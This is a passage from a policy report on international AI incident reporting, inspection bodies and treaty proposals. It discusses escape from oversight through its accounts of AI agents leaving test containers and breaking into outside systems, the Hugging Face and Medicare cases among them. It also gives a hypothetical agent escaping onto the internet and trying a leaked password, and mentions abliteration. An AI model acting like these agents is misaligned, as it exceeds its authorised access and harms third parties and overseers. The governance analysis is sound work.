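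Earlier contacts had produced little on disclosure. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not require either country to tell the other about an AI accident. The two countries' leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

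An incident channel could be most useful when nobody knows who is behind an attack. If an agent escaped from a test at an American company and started copying files from a hospital network in Hangzhou, Chinese investigators, like Hugging Face in July, might be unable to identify the model. They might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. A quick message from Washington saying that a company had lost control of an agent and was shutting it down could prevent retaliation.

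The Chinese side would probably want evidence that the message was true, such as the company's logs, because a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. The company might not want to share its logs, because they could reveal how its model works.

The agreement leaves the practical details unspecified:

- **Triggers.** It is not settled which events require a message. The Soviet Union and the United States were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. For AI, the equivalent might be an agent that enters a system in the other country, or any loss of control, even one with no known victim.
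- **Operators.** A diplomat, a military officer and a technical agency would each be able to answer different questions. A diplomat would probably have to find an engineer before replying to a question about an agent's behaviour.
- **Response times.** A channel helps little if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries already had a line for such conversations.

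Response times matter more for agents than for many other hazards. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days, and OpenAI took another week to connect them to the attack. A rule requiring governments to notify each other the same day would have made no difference until then, because the American government can pass on only what it knows. The channel would work much better if developers in both countries had to report incidents to their own governments first.

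It is unclear whether the two sides held the meeting expected in November. Either way, other countries would have no right to the information Washington and Beijing exchange. If an American company's AI agent entered a Kenyan ministry's servers, Kenya would still have to rely on the company for information, as Australia did.

### The Paris Call, 9 November

France was not on the first list for the Call for Control, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second declaration. Around 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussions by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration.

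The Paris Call lists earlier efforts that its signatories see as groundwork, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting, the Call for Control and a G7 meeting on AI at Evian. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the group's work that year also included the OECD's new questionnaire for companies, launched at a meeting of digital ministers in May. Even so, three of the seven G7 countries (Germany, Italy and the United States) did not sign the Paris Call.

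The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies.

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | Anthropic |
| Canada | Black Forest Labs |
| Finland | Cohere |
| France | Domyn |
| Japan | Hugging Face |
| Netherlands | Microsoft |
| Norway | Mistral AI |
| Sierra Leone | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia |

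Stanciuc instead counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but including Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, was among the research groups that supported the declaration.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only five of the 20 companies behind the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list, and the three Chinese companies among the 20 are not. Also missing from the list are 15 of the first 20 countries to endorse the Call for Control, including Germany, Kenya and Australia. The United Kingdom signed, after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025.

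### What the Paris signatories promised

Many of the declaration's sentences begin with a firm verb but end with a condition. In others, the signatories only "recognize" that something would be valuable, without promising anything.

| Subject | Promised | Only recognised, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All signatories "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | The repository "could" include risk assessments and stress-test results |
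| Outside testing | Developers commit to support it | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reports | A general commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents |
| Shutdown | Developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control" |
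| Liability | Nothing specific | Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers commit to offer confidential channels | Developers "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect researchers |

The promise to publish evaluation results is probably the most useful one for countries without a frontier developer. It covers "our evaluations", and governments signed it as well as companies, so taken literally it means the British AI Security Institute would publish its own non-sensitive findings in a format that officials in Sierra Leone could compare with OpenAI's. At Bletchley, governments had planned only to share results with each other. The new promise's signatories did not decide who would run the repository or when it would open, and whoever holds a result can still withhold it as sensitive.

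Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. On the most natural reading, the conditions about what is appropriate apply to outside testing and not to this disclosure. That makes the disclosure commitment firmer than the equivalent Seoul clause, which let companies withhold information for commercial reasons. But the declaration does not specify who should receive the information or how detailed it must be, so a company could argue that an ordinary system card is enough.

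The Paris promise on shutdown expressly covers training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. This matters because OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test during the summer incident. But a shutdown mechanism would not have helped until somebody noticed the agents, and Hugging Face noticed them first. Developers also cannot shut down open-weight models after release, because they do not control the copies. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they make no specific promise to prevent it.

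The language on incidents is the most disappointing part, given why the meeting took place. The signatories describe a good reporting system that would cover serious cyber and AI control incidents, as well as "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so it could include near misses. The security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July, six days before the break-in, might well have counted. But the signatories only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements to share such information, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in July, both signed, but neither took on a clear duty to report the next such event.

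Macron gave a more generous summary in a post that Stanciuc quotes, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. The general commitment in the text partly supports this, but most of the roughly 50 participants are not signatories.

In a passage that sounds close to regulation, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The AI Act already provides such standards for models sold in France or Finland, but the commitment has no effect where authorities have not set or recognised any.

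The liability clause covers harm that crosses borders, as in the Australian case. Policy makers want clearer laws both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict, since a low cap on damages would give companies certainty but leave victims with less money. The signatories did not choose between them or promise to change any law.

The whistleblower promise is firmer, but its reach depends on where people work. An engineer in San Francisco could send a warning to Norway's government through a secure channel, and Norwegian officials could investigate or alert others, but they could not stop an American employer from firing the engineer. California's SB 53 offers some protection against that, but the US federal government has made no matching promise because the United States did not sign the Paris Call.

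### The criticism from CeSIA

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and adds that it contains no shared risk limits. The text supports both criticisms. It doesn't require anyone to check whether signatories publish their evaluations or install a shutdown mechanism, and it sets no penalty for a company that does neither. The Paris Call also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks stay above the company's own threshold.

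The Paris text is also weaker than the Call for Control on the subjects they share. The Call for Control proposed mandatory testing before release and an international institution. The Paris text supports testing where appropriate and leaves open whether a cooperation mechanism would help. One likely reason is that companies had to sign the Paris text, and it is harder to get their chief executives to accept mandatory testing than to propose it without them.

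Those signatures still have some value, because people can hold a company only to requests it has accepted. Journalists and governments can now ask OpenAI or Microsoft when it will publish its evaluations in the promised format. The Midas Project and METR tracked the Seoul promises in much the same way. Despite that pressure, several companies missed the Seoul deadline, and the Paris signatories did not set one.

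### After Paris

The United Kingdom plans to continue this work through the G20, which includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), Andy Burnham told the Paris meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. He also wanted to advance international AI standards and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate more closely on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

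The United States holds the G20 presidency and is due to host the leaders' summit in Florida in mid-December 2026. It opposed the UN's scientific panel and stayed out of both autumn declarations, so the summit is unlikely to produce a strong text on disclosure.

On 24 November, Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was pressing states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year. His appeal set governments a deadline, which neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call had done. But he cannot compel states to negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to continue pressing them.

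A year would run to late November 2027. Before then, governments will meet at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, the AI summit in Geneva in June and the review of the Global Digital Compact from September. The New York meeting is the most natural starting point, because governments will already be negotiating there. A framework based on existing voluntary texts might be ready within the year, but a treaty would almost certainly take longer because states would have to ratify it after agreeing on the text.

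## Proposals for an international reporting and inspection body

Governments that want a framework within a year can choose from several existing designs. All would get more information from developers, but they differ on which events a company must report, who checks the reports and what happens to a company or country that breaks the rules. Most borrow from older systems for monitoring nuclear material, aircraft, disease outbreaks or money laundering, which have decades of successes and failures to learn from.

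### From a 2023 catalogue to the designs of 2026

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four bodies that governments could create. One would build scientific agreement about risks, as the UN panel now tries to do. Another would widen access to AI, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Most later proposals for disclosure are for a version of this organisation.

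Preparing for serious AI incidents became a separate topic in 2025. That December, after a workshop on AI incidents with OECD experts, The Future Society (2026), a policy non-profit, brought together over 140 people from government, industry, universities and civil society in London.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed at least two versions of an international body in 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that in February he proposed one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In June, AI executives and heads of state at the G7 summit discussed a standards forum that the United States might lead. An OpenAI executive told Semafor and other outlets that the forum would be a place for "the different democratic countries" to work together, which presumably excludes China.

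Altman proposed the American-led forum in a newspaper article on 1 July. It would agree on standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Exclusion could be a strong penalty, because many governments already worry about losing access to American models. But it would put less pressure on the country that builds frontier models, whose information the forum needs most, than on countries that buy them.

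### What Bengio, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each presented proposals to the UN Security Council. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

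*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* sets out the most demanding plan. Before training a system, and again before releasing it, developers would have to convince independent experts that it is safe. They would report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Frontier AI would need a licence, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy do, and companies would have to carry liability insurance.

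According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, Altman said he largely agreed with Bengio. He wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for quick incident reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. He argued that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Bengio wants independent experts to judge that case, but Altman, as reported, did not say who should judge it.

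Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Amodei's three-part proposal. Countries would start with narrow agreements that everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would build evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier models and check each other's promises. They would also adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for incidents "significant to global security".

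The three men also differed on the main dangers. Bengio listed catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman left misuse off his list. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks, although he too warned the Council about concentrated power.

On disclosure, Bengio's and Amodei's proposals differ most in which incidents count. Bengio's rule would cover an OpenAI agent's access to aggregated statistics on Australia's Medicare portal, because it was a security incident. Amodei's might not, because the incident was probably not significant to global security. It was an early sign of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in three weeks later. Amodei's narrower rule has a practical advantage because it resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to two days after the meeting.

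The table compares these plans with the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues (2023), described below.

| Design | Members | What developers or states report | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (July) | Countries and companies that follow its rules | Not specified | The forum's experts | Loss of access to the technology |
| Bengio | All countries | All security incidents, and evidence of safety | Independent experts | Presumably no licence |
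| Altman (September) | All countries | Incidents, and test results in a common form | Countries compare evidence | Not specified |
| Amodei | All countries | Incidents significant to global security | States, through shared verification | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | Countries seeking certification | Evidence that national rules work | An international organisation | Trade restrictions |

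The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to slow down if safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. Each company decides for itself when slowing down is necessary, so the releases don't prove that either broke its promise. An outside body would remove that discretion only if it had the power to overrule the companies' decisions.

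The American government opposed creating such a body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global safety standards. Any of the proposed bodies could begin without the United States, but would then have no authority over the companies whose leaders had asked for rules.

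### What counts as an incident

A shared reporting system needs a shared definition of what to report, and the OECD's experience shows how hard it is to apply one. The OECD's automated monitor labelled Anthropic's test breaches an "AI Incident" because Anthropic's models had entered real companies' systems (OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). In February, the same monitor had labelled a speech by Amodei an "AI Hazard" because he warned of catastrophic harm (OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026)). The hazard category also includes near misses, so a government that used hazard counts to track them could mistake an increase in speeches for an increase in near misses.

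Events are easier to count if they are defined by what a model did, whether or not anyone was hurt. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment in which it is supposed to run. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had not addressed this question, released its logs or fully answered most of his other questions. Four such cases were public, but without the total, nobody outside the company could tell whether such cases were rare.

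A rule could require every developer to answer Casar's question each quarter. It would have to exclude trivial events, since an agent that opens a file in the wrong folder has also crossed a boundary. Developers could report minor cases as a quarterly total and send immediate notices only for serious ones, such as an agent that reaches the internet without permission or hides what it did. They could use the classification system Altman requested to separate minor cases from serious ones.

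Clément Delangue of Hugging Face went further, suggesting to the Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would help defenders recognise the same attack elsewhere, but attackers could also use them to repeat it, so publishing them immediately would be risky. Most of the benefit would remain if companies first sent the traces to the affected organisations and national cybersecurity teams, then published them after the victims had fixed the flaw.

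### Tests that countries can compare

Common evaluation standards would let a government interpret a company's test results. If one company gives its model ten attempts at a hacking task and another allows a thousand, their scores are not comparable. The safety institutes found in their joint exercises that even small differences in method can change a result. A standard would set the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how hard testers must try to draw out its abilities.

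Countries would not all need identical rules. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, a facilitator compared AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters, according to a UN transcript. The comparison fits paperwork, since two governments can accept the same report under different laws, but it fits thresholds less well, because compatible procedures cannot settle a disagreement between countries over whether a model is safe to release.

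Finlay and her co-lead at the Dialogue suggested drawing on existing technical standards, including those of the US standards agency, NIST. They also wanted a few countries to try joint regulatory projects and share the results. Financial regulators do this through the Global Financial Innovation Network, which lets firms test new products in several countries. An AI version could begin with three or four safety institutes testing the same model and comparing findings before the model is released.

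A developer that knows the questions on a standardized test can train its model to pass. The testers could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but companies would then have to accept a result they cannot fully examine. Companies will also want a say in the standards, since they know the technology best. Altman said that standards should not lock in established companies, which is a risk if only the largest developers can afford the tests.

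### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. Developers would report only to their own governments, and the organisation would audit whether each government has adequate rules and enforces them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling specialised chips to that country.

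Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national regulators since 1999 but does not inspect airlines itself. In early 2015, its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO published a red flag against the country. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The audit succeeded because other governments acted on it and Thailand's economy depends heavily on tourism.

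A good audit cannot guarantee that a regulator will catch a particular fault. The US aviation regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. If countries accepted each other's AI certificates in the same way, a mistake by a US or Chinese regulator could affect every country that uses the model.

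Trade penalties for weak regulation also have a precedent. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has its members review one another's laws and practice, then publicly lists the countries with serious weaknesses. It listed 23 jurisdictions as non-cooperative in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 it had removed all of them after they made reforms. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that being on the FATF's later "grey list" reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

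The pressure has changed laws more than practice. In 2022 FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but many still struggled to investigate and prosecute money laundering. Similarly, an AI regulator could pass an audit on the strength of a well-written reporting law, even if it had no engineers who understood the reports. Auditors should therefore review how the regulator handled several real incidents.

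A country's size also affects how well outside pressure works. FATF has put some of its own members on the grey list, including Türkiye and South Africa, but never the United States or China. A threat to cut off access to chips or customers might persuade France or the United Arab Emirates to pass a reporting law. It would be far less effective against the United States, which controls much of the supply of advanced chips. American companies might still want certification if Europe, Japan and India all required it, because losing customers there would be expensive.

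The import ban that Trager et al. describe would be hard to enforce. Customs officers could not tell, for example, whether an engineer had used a chatbot from an uncertified country to design one part of a washing machine. Restricting AI services from uncertified countries would be easier, since there are few large providers and regulators know who they are.

Aviation has thousands of airlines, so ICAO saves a great deal of work by auditing national regulators instead. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen leading developers, and inspecting them directly might be easier than auditing dozens of governments. The better argument for certification is that governments are more likely to accept an audit than foreign inspectors in a laboratory. National regulators can also already search an office or fine a company under their own laws.

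The United States would have to change its laws to qualify, since its main reporting duties come from individual states. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules that include common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Its public policy agenda also supports overriding state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists (OpenAI). A federal agency would give an international organisation one place to audit. But if Congress overrode California's law with weaker reporting rules, everyone would receive less information.

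### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot find

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors visit the sites, compare the declarations with plant records, measure the material, and use cameras and seals to detect anyone moving it between visits. If a country does not comply, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

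The system originally focused on what countries declared. Iraq exploited this before the 1991 Gulf War by running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the countries that accept it.

North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a false declaration. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation. Chemical analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that there had been several operations in different years, and therefore that some plutonium was undeclared. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. The inspectors had given other governments accurate information,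 but the response was up to those governments, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

AI inspectors would have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors. Plutonium leaves traces on walls and equipment, whereas someone can copy a model's parameters onto a few storage drives. Logs are the closest equivalent to those traces, but a company could delete or edit them. If developers had to send a digital fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside body, inspectors could later tell whether anyone had changed the logs, though the fingerprints would not reveal events that the company never logged.

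The risk of exposing trade secrets is one of the main objections to inspections, as it was to the EU's rules. The Additional Protocol deals with a similar problem through "managed access", which lets a country protect commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still answer their question. An AI inspector could run agreed tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the results. Governments would also want the right to refuse inspectors they suspect of spying, as countries can under nuclear safeguards. Iran used this right in September 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, so an AI agreement should limit how many a country can reject.

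Qualified people would be hard to find. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. An AI body would have far fewer places to visit, but it would compete for staff with companies that pay much more. Even with legal authority, the European Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people. Safety institutes could lend staff for individual inspections, and the body could accredit private evaluators. Developers should not choose and pay those evaluators directly, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The body could collect a fee from every developer and assign evaluators itself.

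### Warning other countries quickly

The International Health Regulations offer the closest model for an alert between states. They bind 196 parties, including all World Health Organization (WHO) members when the current version took effect in 2007. A country must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning about it. Four questions guide the decision:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
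2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know the cause. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports and information from other unofficial sources, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

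China missed that deadline at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about pneumonia cases. The WHO asked for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied it on 3 January. The WHO cannot fine a government for a late answer, but its right to use public sources meant it did not have to wait for a formal notification. An AI body would need the same right. For example, Hugging Face published its account of the July attack five days before OpenAI announced its own role in it.

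A country that reports promptly may be punished for it. South Africa told the WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. A government that reported a near miss at its leading AI company might expect other countries to block the company's products. Members could agree to restrict a reported model only when they have evidence of a continuing danger, and to explain any restriction publicly. Governments under pressure at home would sometimes ignore such a rule, as they did with Omicron, but the rule would give the reporting country grounds to complain.

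### Reporting without fear of blame

Companies similarly worry that a frank report might become evidence against them in a lawsuit, and their lawyers would advise them to write as little as possible. If the law also required the insurance that Bengio proposed, companies might fear that each report would raise their premiums. Insurers could reduce that fear by charging more for late or missing reports than for prompt ones.

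Aviation has dealt with this partly by separating learning from punishment. Under ICAO's rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. ICAO also asks countries to investigate serious incidents in which an accident nearly happened.

The American system for pilots goes further. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because pilots did not trust the regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots found in violation within the previous five years. NASA has received around two million reports, which is evidence that people trust the system but does not measure how many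 crashes the reports prevented.

Confidentiality would protect AI companies less well than it protects pilots. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States, so an anonymous report could come from any of them. If an anonymous report described a dangerous new capability that only two companies' models could have, people in the industry would guess the source. Confidentiality would protect individual employees better, because a company with thousands of staff might be unable to identify which engineer had written to the regulator.

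Limited immunity would therefore matter more for developers. A regulator could agree not to fine a company over a near miss that it reported on time, and the law could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court. The protection should end if the company hid evidence or failed to fix the same problem after an earlier report. Victims should still be able to use logs and other evidence to claim compensation, so that a company can't avoid paying for damage by reporting it quickly.

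### One near miss, from detection to alert

Suppose a developer in Toronto is testing an agent that finds a way onto the internet. It tries to log in to a university server in Chile with a leaked password, but the login fails because the university has changed the password. Nobody is hurt, so the EU's definition of a serious incident would exclude the event. The timetable below shows how a system could handle it by combining the health regulations' deadlines with aviation's protection for reporters.

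| Time since detection | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Developer | Stops the agent, saves its logs and starts the clock, even if the cause is unclear |
| Within 24 hours | Developer | Sends Canada's regulator a short notice with the model's name, what it did and whether copies may still be running |
| Within 72 hours | Canada's regulator | Decides whether the event could matter to other countries |
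| Within 96 hours | Canada's regulator | Notifies the international body |
| The same day | International body | Warns Chile directly and sends a restricted alert to every member |
| Within 15 days | Developer | Sends the regulator a full report with logs |

The regulator could adapt the questions used to decide whether a health event must be reported. For example, if an AI agent broke into servers and its developer had not expected it, the break-in could do serious harm, and customers in other countries may use the same model. Any two of these conditions would be enough to require a notification.

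The alert includes the internet addresses the agent used, the names of the files it created and the dates it was active. It leaves out how the agent escaped, because the same method might work at another company. Each country has named one contact point that someone monitors day and night, so the message does not wait in a public mailbox.

The contact point in Nairobi asks government agencies to search their records. A ministry finds one of the listed files on its server, dated two weeks earlier. Kenya informs the international body, which tells Canada's regulator, and the developer learns that its agent had escaped before and succeeded that time. The near miss has revealed an intrusion that neither the company nor the ministry had noticed.

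The company reported on time, so the regulator does not fine it for the failed login in Chile. Kenya can still claim the cost of cleaning up its server. If the logs show that staff knew about the earlier intrusion and did not report it, the company loses its immunity. If Canada's regulator had received the notice and done nothing, auditors could find this in its files at the next review, and Canada would risk losing its certificate.

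On this timetable, the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July 2026 could have led to an international alert by 9 July, two days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. For that to happen, OpenAI would have had to report the incident before knowing the cause, and the United States would have had to be a member.

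## Proposals for a binding treaty, and the case against one

A reporting body could warn governments about a dangerous model, but it could not stop a company from training one. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and AI company employees have proposed ways to limit development. Governments would then need disclosure to check whether companies and rival countries were complying. To enforce a ban on large training runs, for example, inspectors would have to know where AI chips are and what they are being used for, even when nothing has gone wrong.

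### Red lines, pacing and a moratorium

CeSIA and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly that September. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Examples include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and building a model that can copy itself without human authorisation. The organisers leave the final list to scientists and diplomats.

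A treaty would contain the bans, and each country would write them into law, license and audit advanced systems, and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check systems from any company or country. Some bans would be much easier to check than others. A tester can ask a chatbot whether it is human, but a country could easily hide its use of AI in nuclear command. Governments have yet to agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give.

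The organisers hoped that states would endorse the first red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and define more at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, but states did neither. Governments have come closest with the Call for Control, whose endorsers want only to explore creating an institution.

AI company employees made a more cautious request in a letter called Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it. The letter specifies no trigger, inspector or penalty, because the signatories want governments to work those out before anyone needs them.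 They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) also describes this problem.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted the letter with an early count of signatories by company. The signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and roughly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter played down the danger. Soares argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it was safe.

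Two groups went further in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI told companies that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would halt frontier development regardless of test results. Governments would still have to define the frontier, choose someone to confirm that laboratories had stopped, and decide what to do about any that had not.

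Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Audits suit rules about procedure, such as whether a company tested a model before its own staff started using it. Checking a limit on the size of training runs also requires measuring the chips.

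### A draft treaty, step by step

The most detailed plan is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, which could add members later. Either of the two countries could veto any decision.

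The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU starts to require risk assessments and incident reports. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of controls. Checking compliance would take five steps:

1. Within 120 days, each country gives a new technical body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. It lists the chips' location, quantity and serial numbers, and updates the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.
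2. Countries keep these clusters in places that inspectors can visit. A company can keep its large data centre, but the owner of a small cluster may have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.
3. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared site. Countries announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead.
4. At each site, inspectors use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to work out what the chips are doing. They can also rerun declared work to see whether the results match. If they still cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off.
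5. Before a training run that needs approval, the developer discloses all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.

A country that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection. The suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the Council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

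Informants could partly make up for this. An engineer who knew about an undeclared data centre could report it anonymously, and a confidentiality clause in the engineer's contract would have no force. Member countries would offer asylum to informants and their families. Asylum would protect informants much more than the Paris Call's promise of confidential channels, because they could leave a country where the government or a company wanted to punish them.

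Penalties would start with extra monitoring, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not accept that a training run is an armed attack. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large clusters.

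| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Inspector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
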